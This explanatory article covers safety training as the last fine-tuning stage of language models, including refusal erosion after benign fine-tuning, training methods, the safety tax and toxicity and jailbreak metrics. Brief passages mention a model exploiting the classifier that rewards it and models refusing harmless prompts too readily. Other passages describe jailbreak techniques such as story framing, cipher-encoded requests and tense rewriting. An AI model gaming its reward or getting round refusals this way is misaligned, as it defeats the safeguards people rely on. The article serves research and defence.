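# Safety training as the last stage of fine-tuning: effects on toxicity, jailbreaks and general capability

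## What a final safety stage is and why it is used

A safety stage is a separate round of training on safety data that a developer gives a language model after training it for its tasks and before releasing it. It aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, while still doing its ordinary work. All of a model's abilities depend on a single set of numbers, its weights, which every round of training adjusts. Training a model to refuse requests can therefore damage its other skills, and vice versa.

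### The order of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained one family of models. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, scientific papers and other documents. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on 50 or 100 billion more to get it used to long documents. The result is a base model, which has most of the knowledge that the finished system will have but little practice in answering as an assistant.

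Instruction tuning supplies that practice and turns the base model into a chat model. The Olmo team did it in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to reproduce given answers token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then used pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good answers to new prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which reasons at length in writing before it answers, the base training took about 47 days and the later steps took about 9.

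Many finished chat models then go through task fine-tuning, often by another organization, on material such as medical questions, computer code or mathematics. This training may use LoRA, which needs less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The safety stage, where there is one, follows. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that was trained on 291,223 general instruction examples and then given a separate round of safety training with LoRA. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same order for reasoning models, with reasoning training first, safety training second and deployment third. In its own workflow, NVIDIA recommends that developers test both the model's safety and its accuracy on the intended task after safety training, and release the model only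 if both results meet their thresholds.

### Why safety often comes last

Developers can train for safety before the final stage. Olmo 3 has no separate safety stage, yet its first instruction-tuning step, SFT, removed most unsafe answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested each released version of the 7-billion-parameter model on unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, and the non-reasoning chat model gave unsafe answers to 3.0% after SFT. The rate rose after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. That rise is too small to mean much by itself, but on a second test, AILuminate, the rate doubled from 4.8% to 9.8% between the same two points, so the model lost some of its early safety gains.

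The loss can be much larger when somebody else continues the training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after this training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly, another general instruction set, raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. The Llama runs followed the officially recommended settings, so careless training does not explain the result, although higher learning rates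 and smaller batches generally made the answers more harmful.

Newer models behave in much the same way, though the effect depends on the dataset. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, but this rose to between 34% and 59% after 200 training steps with LoRA on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding requests. Training on grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) or medical exam questions mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

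Fine-tuning on mathematics does not always leave refusals intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after GSM8K training, although Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept its refusals after training on the same dataset. Differences in the training recipe may explain the conflict. Chance also plays a part. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, harmful compliance sometimes differed by as much as 26 points. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) covers models that take actions instead of only chatting. Further training for helpfulness did not cause the dramatic loss of safety that the researchers had predicted, but these models scored poorly on safety to begin with, so they may have had less to lose. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but the extent is hard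 to predict from the dataset alone.

If later training can weaken a model's refusals, the obvious remedy is to teach refusals last. This order also suits a company that starts from another developer's chat model. Such a company usually cannot redo the earlier stages, but it can add a short round of safety training at the end.

### Toxic language, harmful compliance and jailbreaks

"Safety" covers several behaviours that need not improve together. One is avoiding toxic language. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to comment on a losing football team and get a string of insults about the fans. The request is harmless, and only the wording of the answer is at fault. Researchers measure this with a toxicity rate, the share of a model's outputs that a classifier scores above a set threshold for abusive or hateful language.

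Complying with a plainly harmful request is a different fault. One of Cao and colleagues' test requests asks for the most effective tools for scraping email addresses, a way to collect targets for spam. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered with a numbered list of products. The list is polite and contains nothing a toxicity classifier is meant to flag.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user might ask for a short story in which a marketing manager reads a list of her favourite email-scraping tools aloud to a colleague. The story would give the same information as a direct answer, but the request no longer looks like the ones the model learned to decline. Jailbreak success is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, as decided by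 a judge.

Training on plainly worded requests and refusals could stop the numbered list without fixing the other two faults. The insults came in reply to a harmless question, so there was nothing to refuse, and the story may be too unlike the training examples for the refusal to carry over. Training a model to avoid toxic language could likewise leave it just as likely to help a spammer.

Experiments show that a model's compliance with unsafe requests can change separately from the toxicity of its answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on harmless instructions, and both then complied with more unsafe requests. The researchers also used Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, to score the answers that fulfilled requests for hate speech. Mistral's answers had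 become more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. The average toxicity of Llama's answers changed much less, even though Llama complied more often. In one case, the judge marked a Llama answer as fulfilling a hateful request although the text was essentially harmless.

Safety training can also improve one measure of safety while worsening another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data with a round of DPO. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.7, while its score on a test of stereotyping fell from 89.9 to 70.3 (higher is safer on both). They also attacked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an automated method that uses optimization to search for jailbreaks. The attack succeeded 82% of the time before safety training and 32% after a round of SFT.

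### The safety tax

The price of a safety stage has a name of its own. Huang and colleagues introduced "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability that they saw after safety training, and "alignment tax" is the older and broader term for losses from any alignment training. As a formula:

$$\text{safety tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

Here $S_{\text{before}}$ is the model's score on a capability test just before the safety stage, and $S_{\text{after}}$ is its score on the same test just after. The result is positive if the score fell and negative if it rose.

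Definitions of the safety tax differ on whether a loss of general performance is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the tax as a sacrifice of general performance that "inevitably" follows from fine-tuning on safety data. Under the formal definition in *SAVeR²* (2026), there is no tax when the later score is equal to or higher than the earlier one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. A definition that allows for no loss is more useful because experiments can then determine whether there is a tax and how large it is.

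The numbers in the following example are invented. A company fine-tunes a chat model on mathematics and then adds a safety stage. At each point, it tests the model on a mathematics test, a set of harmful requests and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Invented figures | Chat model | After mathematics fine-tuning | After safety stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
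| Mathematics test | 50.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Harmful requests answered | 3% | 25% | 4% |

The safety tax is 67.0 − 66.5 = 0.5 points on MMLU and 70.0 − 66.0 = 4.0 points on mathematics. A company that reported only MMLU would say the safety stage had almost no effect on capability, although it erased a fifth of the gain from mathematics training. The choice of baseline matters just as much as the choice of benchmark. Compared with the original chat model, the final model is 16 points better at mathematics, which hides the tax. On MMLU, the same comparison overstates the tax, because mathematics training caused 1.0 of the 1.5 points lost.

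Real results also vary from test to test. When Sun and colleagues applied SFT on safety data to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model lost 1.5 points on MMLU and 7.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, did not change.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The general reason to expect a tax is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Training measures the model's error on the current data (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the current data contain only harmful requests and refusals, nothing in the procedure checks whether the model can still do algebra. Researchers also describe a stability–plasticity dilemma, in which a network must be plastic enough to learn the new behaviour but stable enough to keep the old.

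A little calculus shows when the damage occurs. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on some older skill. One training step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. To a first approximation, which Sun and colleagues take as the basis of their method, the loss on the older skill then changes by

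$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \langle g_{\text{old}},\, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, so the step raises the old loss and the skill suffers. If it is zero, they are at right angles and the step leaves the skill unchanged. If it is positive, they broadly agree and the skill improves. Forgetting is therefore a reason to expect a tax, but it doesn't make one inevitable. Sun and colleagues list other possible causes, including the choice of data, badly specified objectives, optimizer settings, sensitive benchmarks and poorly calibrated refusals. For example, a model that refuses too readily can lose marks on a chemistry question it still knows how to answer.

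The same mechanism could explain why task fine-tuning weakens refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested it as one possible cause, along with a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Later evidence supports a limited version of the idea. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The resulting model was far less harmful than versions trained on the datasets' original answers, which suggests that the new content causes the harm, not fine-tuning itself. However, fine-tuned models seem to still recognize harmful requests but are less inclined to refuse them. Cao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the internal states of the original chat models, and these classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 fine-tuned versions.

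That is encouraging for a final safety stage, since re-teaching a response should be easier than re-teaching the distinction behind it. Experiments are needed to show whether the stage restores refusals for both plain and disguised requests. They are also needed to show whether it makes a model's language less toxic, which refusal training does not directly aim to do, and which capability tests the model does worse on afterwards, and by how many points.

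## How refusal training is carried out

Refusal training begins with a collection of harmful prompts. The developer writes or generates a refusal for each one, adds harmless and borderline prompts with helpful answers, and usually mixes in general instruction data. After training the model on this data, the developer tests it again for safety and capability.

### Preparing the data

Developers can take harmful prompts from public collections. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, merged nine such collections into a set of 2,949 dangerous requests called Egida and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They rewrote the requests in about 20 jailbreak styles, for example by putting them in the past tense or hiding them in Python code, which brought the total to 61,830 prompts. They kept some topics and jailbreak styles out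 of the training data so they could later test whether the model had learned more than the examples themselves.

The simplest answer to a harmful prompt is a fixed sentence of refusal, but many prompts call for something better. NVIDIA's technical report on one of its open models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes wrapping unsafe prompts in templates that steer the answer. The template for prompts about self-harm, for instance, encourages the use of a suicide-prevention helpline. The report on a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes a more systematic method. Small classifiers check prompts for features such as a risk of self-harm or hidden malicious instructions, and the system then chooses a type of response, such as offering support, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering only the harmless part of the request. In both projects, another classifier filters out unsafe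 answers before training.

Harmless prompts are necessary because a model that sees only refusals can do well in training by refusing everything. It can also learn to associate refusal with harmless features of a prompt, such as its length or first word. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, notes that without added harmless prompts, its safety data would have paired short requests, such as those starting with "Write" or "Explain", almost entirely with refusals. The researchers therefore used another language model to turn short prompts from a safety dataset into harmless requests with the same structure, keeping the sensitive wording where it sounded natural. They also added general instruction data after removing every reply that opened with a refusal.

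The finished dataset has three main kinds of example. The requests below are invented.

| Kind of example | Request | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Tools for collecting email addresses to send spam | A refusal, perhaps with a reason |
| Borderline | Ways for a shop to stop bots collecting addresses from its website | A full, practical answer |
| General | A summary of a news article | An ordinary helpful answer |

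### Supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt $x$ and an answer from this dataset with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and each term uses the probability of the correct next token given the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.5. Each token adds $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss, for a total of 6.93 nats. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the total falls to 1.05 nats, and the chance of the model writing that exact refusal rises from about 0.1% to 35%.

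The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss uses the same formula for a refusal as for a solution to an algebra problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, writes this loss as an average over general and safety data combined. Because refusals are short, the averaging method affects how much weight they receive. If a batch contains a ten-token refusal and a 1,000-token mathematics solution, averaging over all tokens gives the refusal about 1% of the weight, while averaging within each conversation first gives it 50%.

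*Nemotron 3 Super* used both methods, starting with the average over all tokens and then switching to the average per conversation. NVIDIA switched because a single stage of SFT had made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. The choice of average also determines how strongly a short refusal affects the weights.

### Direct preference optimization

SFT trains the model only on answers it should give, whereas DPO also trains it to avoid rejected answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used unsafe answers from the model they wanted to train as the rejected answers, and safe answers from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, as the chosen ones.

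Preference pairs can also teach a model not to refuse harmless prompts. In the pairs described in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. NVIDIA used these pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, but the same format works for DPO.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the loss for a single pair as

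$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big), \qquad \rho_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The log-ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ measure how much more or less likely the chosen and rejected answers have each become since training began.

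Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for a refusal and −3 for a harmful answer. The refusal is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the harmful answer is about one-twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is $-\ln 0.622 \approx 0.474$, down from 0.693 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero.

The size of each update depends on how badly the model orders the pair. In this example the weighting factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378, so the pair has less influence on the weights. The setting $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference, and a lower value allows larger changes. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios would give a loss of only 0.079, so moving further could reduce the loss very little.

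The DPO loss measures changes relative to the reference model, not how often the model refuses. If a refusal started with a probability of one in a million, making it 7.4 times as likely would still leave it extremely rare. This may help explain why DPO failed on Menezes and colleagues' Brazilian-Portuguese models. They tried it three times before turning to SFT, and none of the attempts stopped the models from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 harmful prompts that it had not seen in training. Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to a small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply.

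### Full and low-rank updates

Either loss works with full fine-tuning or with LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the low-rank method as a cheaper way to fine-tune large models. A weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Training adjusts only the $d \times r$ matrix $B$ and the $r \times k$ matrix $A$. The developer chooses a small rank $r$, and $\alpha$ scales the update. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

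For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA with rank 16 trains $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$, or about 0.8% as many. With rank 1 it trains 8,192, or about 0.05%. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A developer can add $BA$ to the original matrix after training, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

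A low rank also limits what the update can do. At rank 1, $A$ reduces the input to a single number and $B$ turns that number into a change along one fixed direction. Such an update could, for example, make a layer detect harmful requests and push the model towards refusing them, but it can change little else about what the layer does.

### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

In SFT and ordinary DPO, the developer fixes the answers before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains and receives a score for each. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard objective as

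$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second penalizes moving away from the reference model. DPO derives from the same objective but needs no separate reward model.

For safety, the reward usually comes from a model trained to recognize unsafe answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. This model scores one answer at a time, while a separate reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek introduced these two rewards in the final training stage, after earlier stages had established the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also continued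 to reward correct reasoning during that stage.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a harmful request, and six refusals score 1 while two harmful answers score 0. The average score is 0.75, so each refusal is 0.25 above average and each harmful answer is 0.75 below. After rescaling these differences, the algorithm makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely. If all eight answers were refusals, every difference would be zero and the scores would not change the model.

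Training prompts have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA ran an automated attack on an early version of the model, repeatedly rewriting harmful prompts. It then used the most successful rewrites for reinforcement learning.

If training rewards only safety, a model can get the highest score by refusing every request. NVIDIA added a separate set of tasks to reduce over-refusal. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unhelpful refusal earns little reward (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

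### Reasoning over a written policy

All the methods described above teach a safety policy indirectly, through examples or scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the policy and trains the model to apply it before answering. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, without safety data. It then creates safety examples by putting the relevant policy text in the model's instructions and having the model reason about a prompt and answer it. A second model with access to the policy filters the examples.

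OpenAI removes the policy text from the instructions in these examples before using them for SFT, but keeps the reasoning that refers to it. The trained model therefore has to recall the policy from its weights. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, considers the policy on helping people evade the police, and refuses. A model that had learned to refuse only plainly worded requests might not have refused this one.

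OpenAI found that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from teaching o1 the policy.

### Testing the model again

The DPO failure shows that a developer has to test the answers a model actually writes instead of relying on training metrics. The tests also need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The rise in unsafe answers after DPO that Latif and colleagues measured in the Olmo 3 chat model also appeared in the reasoning version. In the chat model, the rise appears to be partly a side effect of reducing needless refusals, based on figures from Ettinger and colleagues. Between SFT and the final model, the chat model's score on harmful jailbreak prompts fell from 80.9 to 69.1, while its score on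 similar but harmless prompts rose from 88.1 to 98.0 (higher is better on both).

The judge should also be independent of the training. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small model with reinforcement learning to give safer answers. The team used its own safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to guide the training but two other models to judge the results, because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the classifier that rewards it. The team also retested the model on mathematics, coding, science knowledge and general helpfulness.

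### What developers report using

The published accounts from 2025 and 2026 show several combinations of these methods.

| Model | Reported safety training | Place in the training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reinforcement learning with a safety reward | Final stage, together with rewards for helpfulness and reasoning |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Deliberative alignment, using SFT and then reinforcement learning | After training for helpfulness |
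| GPT-5 (2025) | The same two steps, with rewards for answers that are both safe and helpful | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | SFT, then reinforcement learning with a reward model trained partly on safety pairs | Mixed with other training |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | SFT, then reinforcement learning on jailbreak and over-refusal tasks | Mixed with other training |
| Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 (2026) | SFT with LoRA | Separate final stage |

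DPO is also still used. Olmo 3's training included a general round of it, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend it as a cheap addition to existing chat models. They estimate that their largest training runs would cost about $3 in rented computing for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and $20 for one with 70 or 72 billion. NVIDIA publishes a safety recipe that combines SFT with reinforcement learning, for companies that adapt open models.

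In this small group, the large developers train for safety with reinforcement learning and often combine it with other goals. The smallest project uses a separate final round of SFT, which is also common in research because it is cheap and easy to control. Experiments with this method are directly relevant to a company adapting an existing model, but they test a much simpler procedure than those used to train GPT-5 or Nemotron.

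### Choices that shape the result

Safety training with SFT can differ greatly between developers, including in the form of the refusal. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used a dataset that pairs harmful requests with direct refusals. Such refusals are easy to produce and learn, but they also train a reasoning model to answer without much thought, and that habit could carry over to mathematics. The alternative is to include reasoning about why the request is unsafe, as OpenAI does. *Nemotron 3 Super* also does this, with a short passage of reasoning before the final answer.

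The source of the answers also matters. Text from another model will usually contain words and phrases to which the target model assigns low probability. These raise the SFT loss, so training changes the target model's style as well as its tendency to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids much of this by sampling answers from the target model itself. Since that model may not refuse when it should, the researchers also instruct it to write one refusal for each prompt. The approach fits the earlier finding by Fraser and colleagues that a model stayed much safer when fine-tuned on its own answers. However, it does not guarantee success, since one of the failed DPO attempts by Menezes and colleagues also used the model's own answers.

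Developers disagree about how much general data to include. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier research in which making refusals about 5% of the SFT data was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, however, advise against mixing safe requests into DPO data. The first recommendation concerns general instruction tuning, while the second is for a short extra round of training on a finished chat model. NVIDIA's experience with reinforcement learning favours mixing. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, training on one type of task at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training on all task types together gave steady gains.

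The number of epochs, or passes through the data, determines how many times the model sees each refusal. With 2,000 examples and a batch size of 16, one epoch takes 125 training steps and five take 625. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared several SFT runs and found that doubling the epochs from three to six did not improve the balance between safety and over-refusal. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, mattered more. Learning rates also vary widely between studies. The DPO runs in that paper used a rate 3,000 times as high as the one Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used for their smaller models, so the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how much training has changed a model.

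The last choice is between full and low-rank (LoRA) updates. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full safety training of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model changed most layers in many directions, with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100. They suspected that refusals need far fewer directions and that the rest of the change damages reasoning. LoRA preserved most of the reasoning ability in their reasoning models, but it had no such advantage in a small chat model. They trained for five epochs with full fine-tuning and ten with LoRA, but tested the models after every epoch, so the comparison does not depend on a single stopping point.

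## How toxicity, jailbreaks, over-refusal and capability are measured

Developers measure the effects of a safety stage by giving the model the same prompts before and after that stage and comparing the scores. Scores can also change by chance, or because the prompts, the settings used to generate the answers, or the person or program grading them differed between the two tests.

### Toxic language

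*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of toxic language. It contains 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from a web page linked on Reddit. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves. A language model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective API gives every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

Researchers summarize these scores in several ways. Let $t_{p,i}$ be the score of continuation $i$ of prompt $p$. There are $P$ prompts with $K$ continuations each, and the threshold is 0.5. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

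$$\text{toxicity rate} = \frac{1}{PK}\sum_{p}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[t_{p,i} \ge 0.5]$$

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \max_i t_{p,i}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_i t_{p,i} \ge 0.5\big]$$

Suppose a model continues each of two prompts four times. The scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. One of the eight outputs is toxic, so the toxicity rate is 12.5%. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.45. The toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts led to at least one toxic output.

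The last two measures describe a model's worst outputs, and *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual model, notes that both rise with the number of continuations. Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 48% for GPT-2 on the non-toxic prompts. If all those prompts were equally risky, only 2.6% of individual outputs would be toxic, and the toxicity probability with 10 continuations per prompt would have been 23%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, uses 10. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name "toxicity probability" for a different measure, an average score.

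RealToxicityPrompts suits models that simply continue text. A chat model may decline to continue an offensive sentence, and a polite refusal gets a toxicity score close to zero. Refusal training can therefore lower the toxicity rate without changing how the model writes when it does answer.

Toxicity classifiers also rely heavily on swear words and slurs, so they can miss hate in polite language. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half harmless. 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. Perspective and other classifiers misclassify some of them, rating veiled insults as neutral and harmless sentences that mention a minority as hateful.

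Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen to train and test classifiers, but researchers also use it to test language models in two ways, and a "ToxiGen score" can refer to either. Some researchers have the model continue ToxiGen's toxic statements and score the continuations. Others ask the model to label statements as hateful or harmless, which tests whether it recognizes hate rather than how often it produces it.

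Toxicity rates from different classifiers are not comparable, because the classifiers measure different things. Perspective scores rudeness and disrespect that could drive people out of a conversation. A hate-speech classifier detects attacks on protected groups, so it could pass insults about football fans that Perspective would flag.

Even a shared threshold of 0.5 does not solve the problem. Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, because Perspective's developers adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real collections of text. They also report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. If so, it would miss abuse that appears later in a long chatbot answer.

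### The end of Perspective API

Perspective became the standard toxicity scorer because it was free, fast and already built into the main benchmarks. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close it on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes results based on Perspective impossible to reproduce. These results were already unstable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without fixed version labels. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also reordered the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a large benchmark suite.

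Mixing old and new toxicity scores had already misled researchers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the original continuations from several models and found lower toxicity than the published figures. A new model scored in 2023 could thus look less toxic than an older one only because the classifier had become more lenient.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but they can't use it to score the outputs of new models. The available replacements for Perspective also have weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages instead of 18. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Open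 safety classifiers such as Llama Guard use a definition of harm written in the prompt, so changing the prompt can change the result.

Despite the closure, a developer that has kept its model's outputs from before and after safety training can still compare them by scoring both sets with one fixed version of an open classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated open classifier.

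### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

The attack success rate (ASR) needs a set of harmful requests, a way of presenting them and a judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a given harmful behaviour $y$ as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the test prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The ASR measures harmful compliance when the prompts are plain requests, and resistance to a particular attack when that attack has rewritten them. One model can have very different ASRs on the two kinds of prompt.

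Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 involve only text. They include cybercrime, harassment and copyright violations, and 100 of them come with background material that makes the request too specific for a search engine to answer. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the maximum answer length at 512 tokens because they found that this length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for set phrases.

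Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were more concerned with the quality of the questions and answers. In AdvBench, an older and popular set, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, and other sets contain questions that nobody could answer. StrongREJECT has 313 specific, answerable requests in six categories that the leading models refused when asked plainly. It grades each answer with the formula

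$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales those ratings to between 0 and 1. A non-refusing answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. An answer that agrees to help but offers only vague nonsense scores 0, the same as a refusal. Some papers reverse the scale so that higher is safer, as Sun and colleagues did in the DPO results described earlier.

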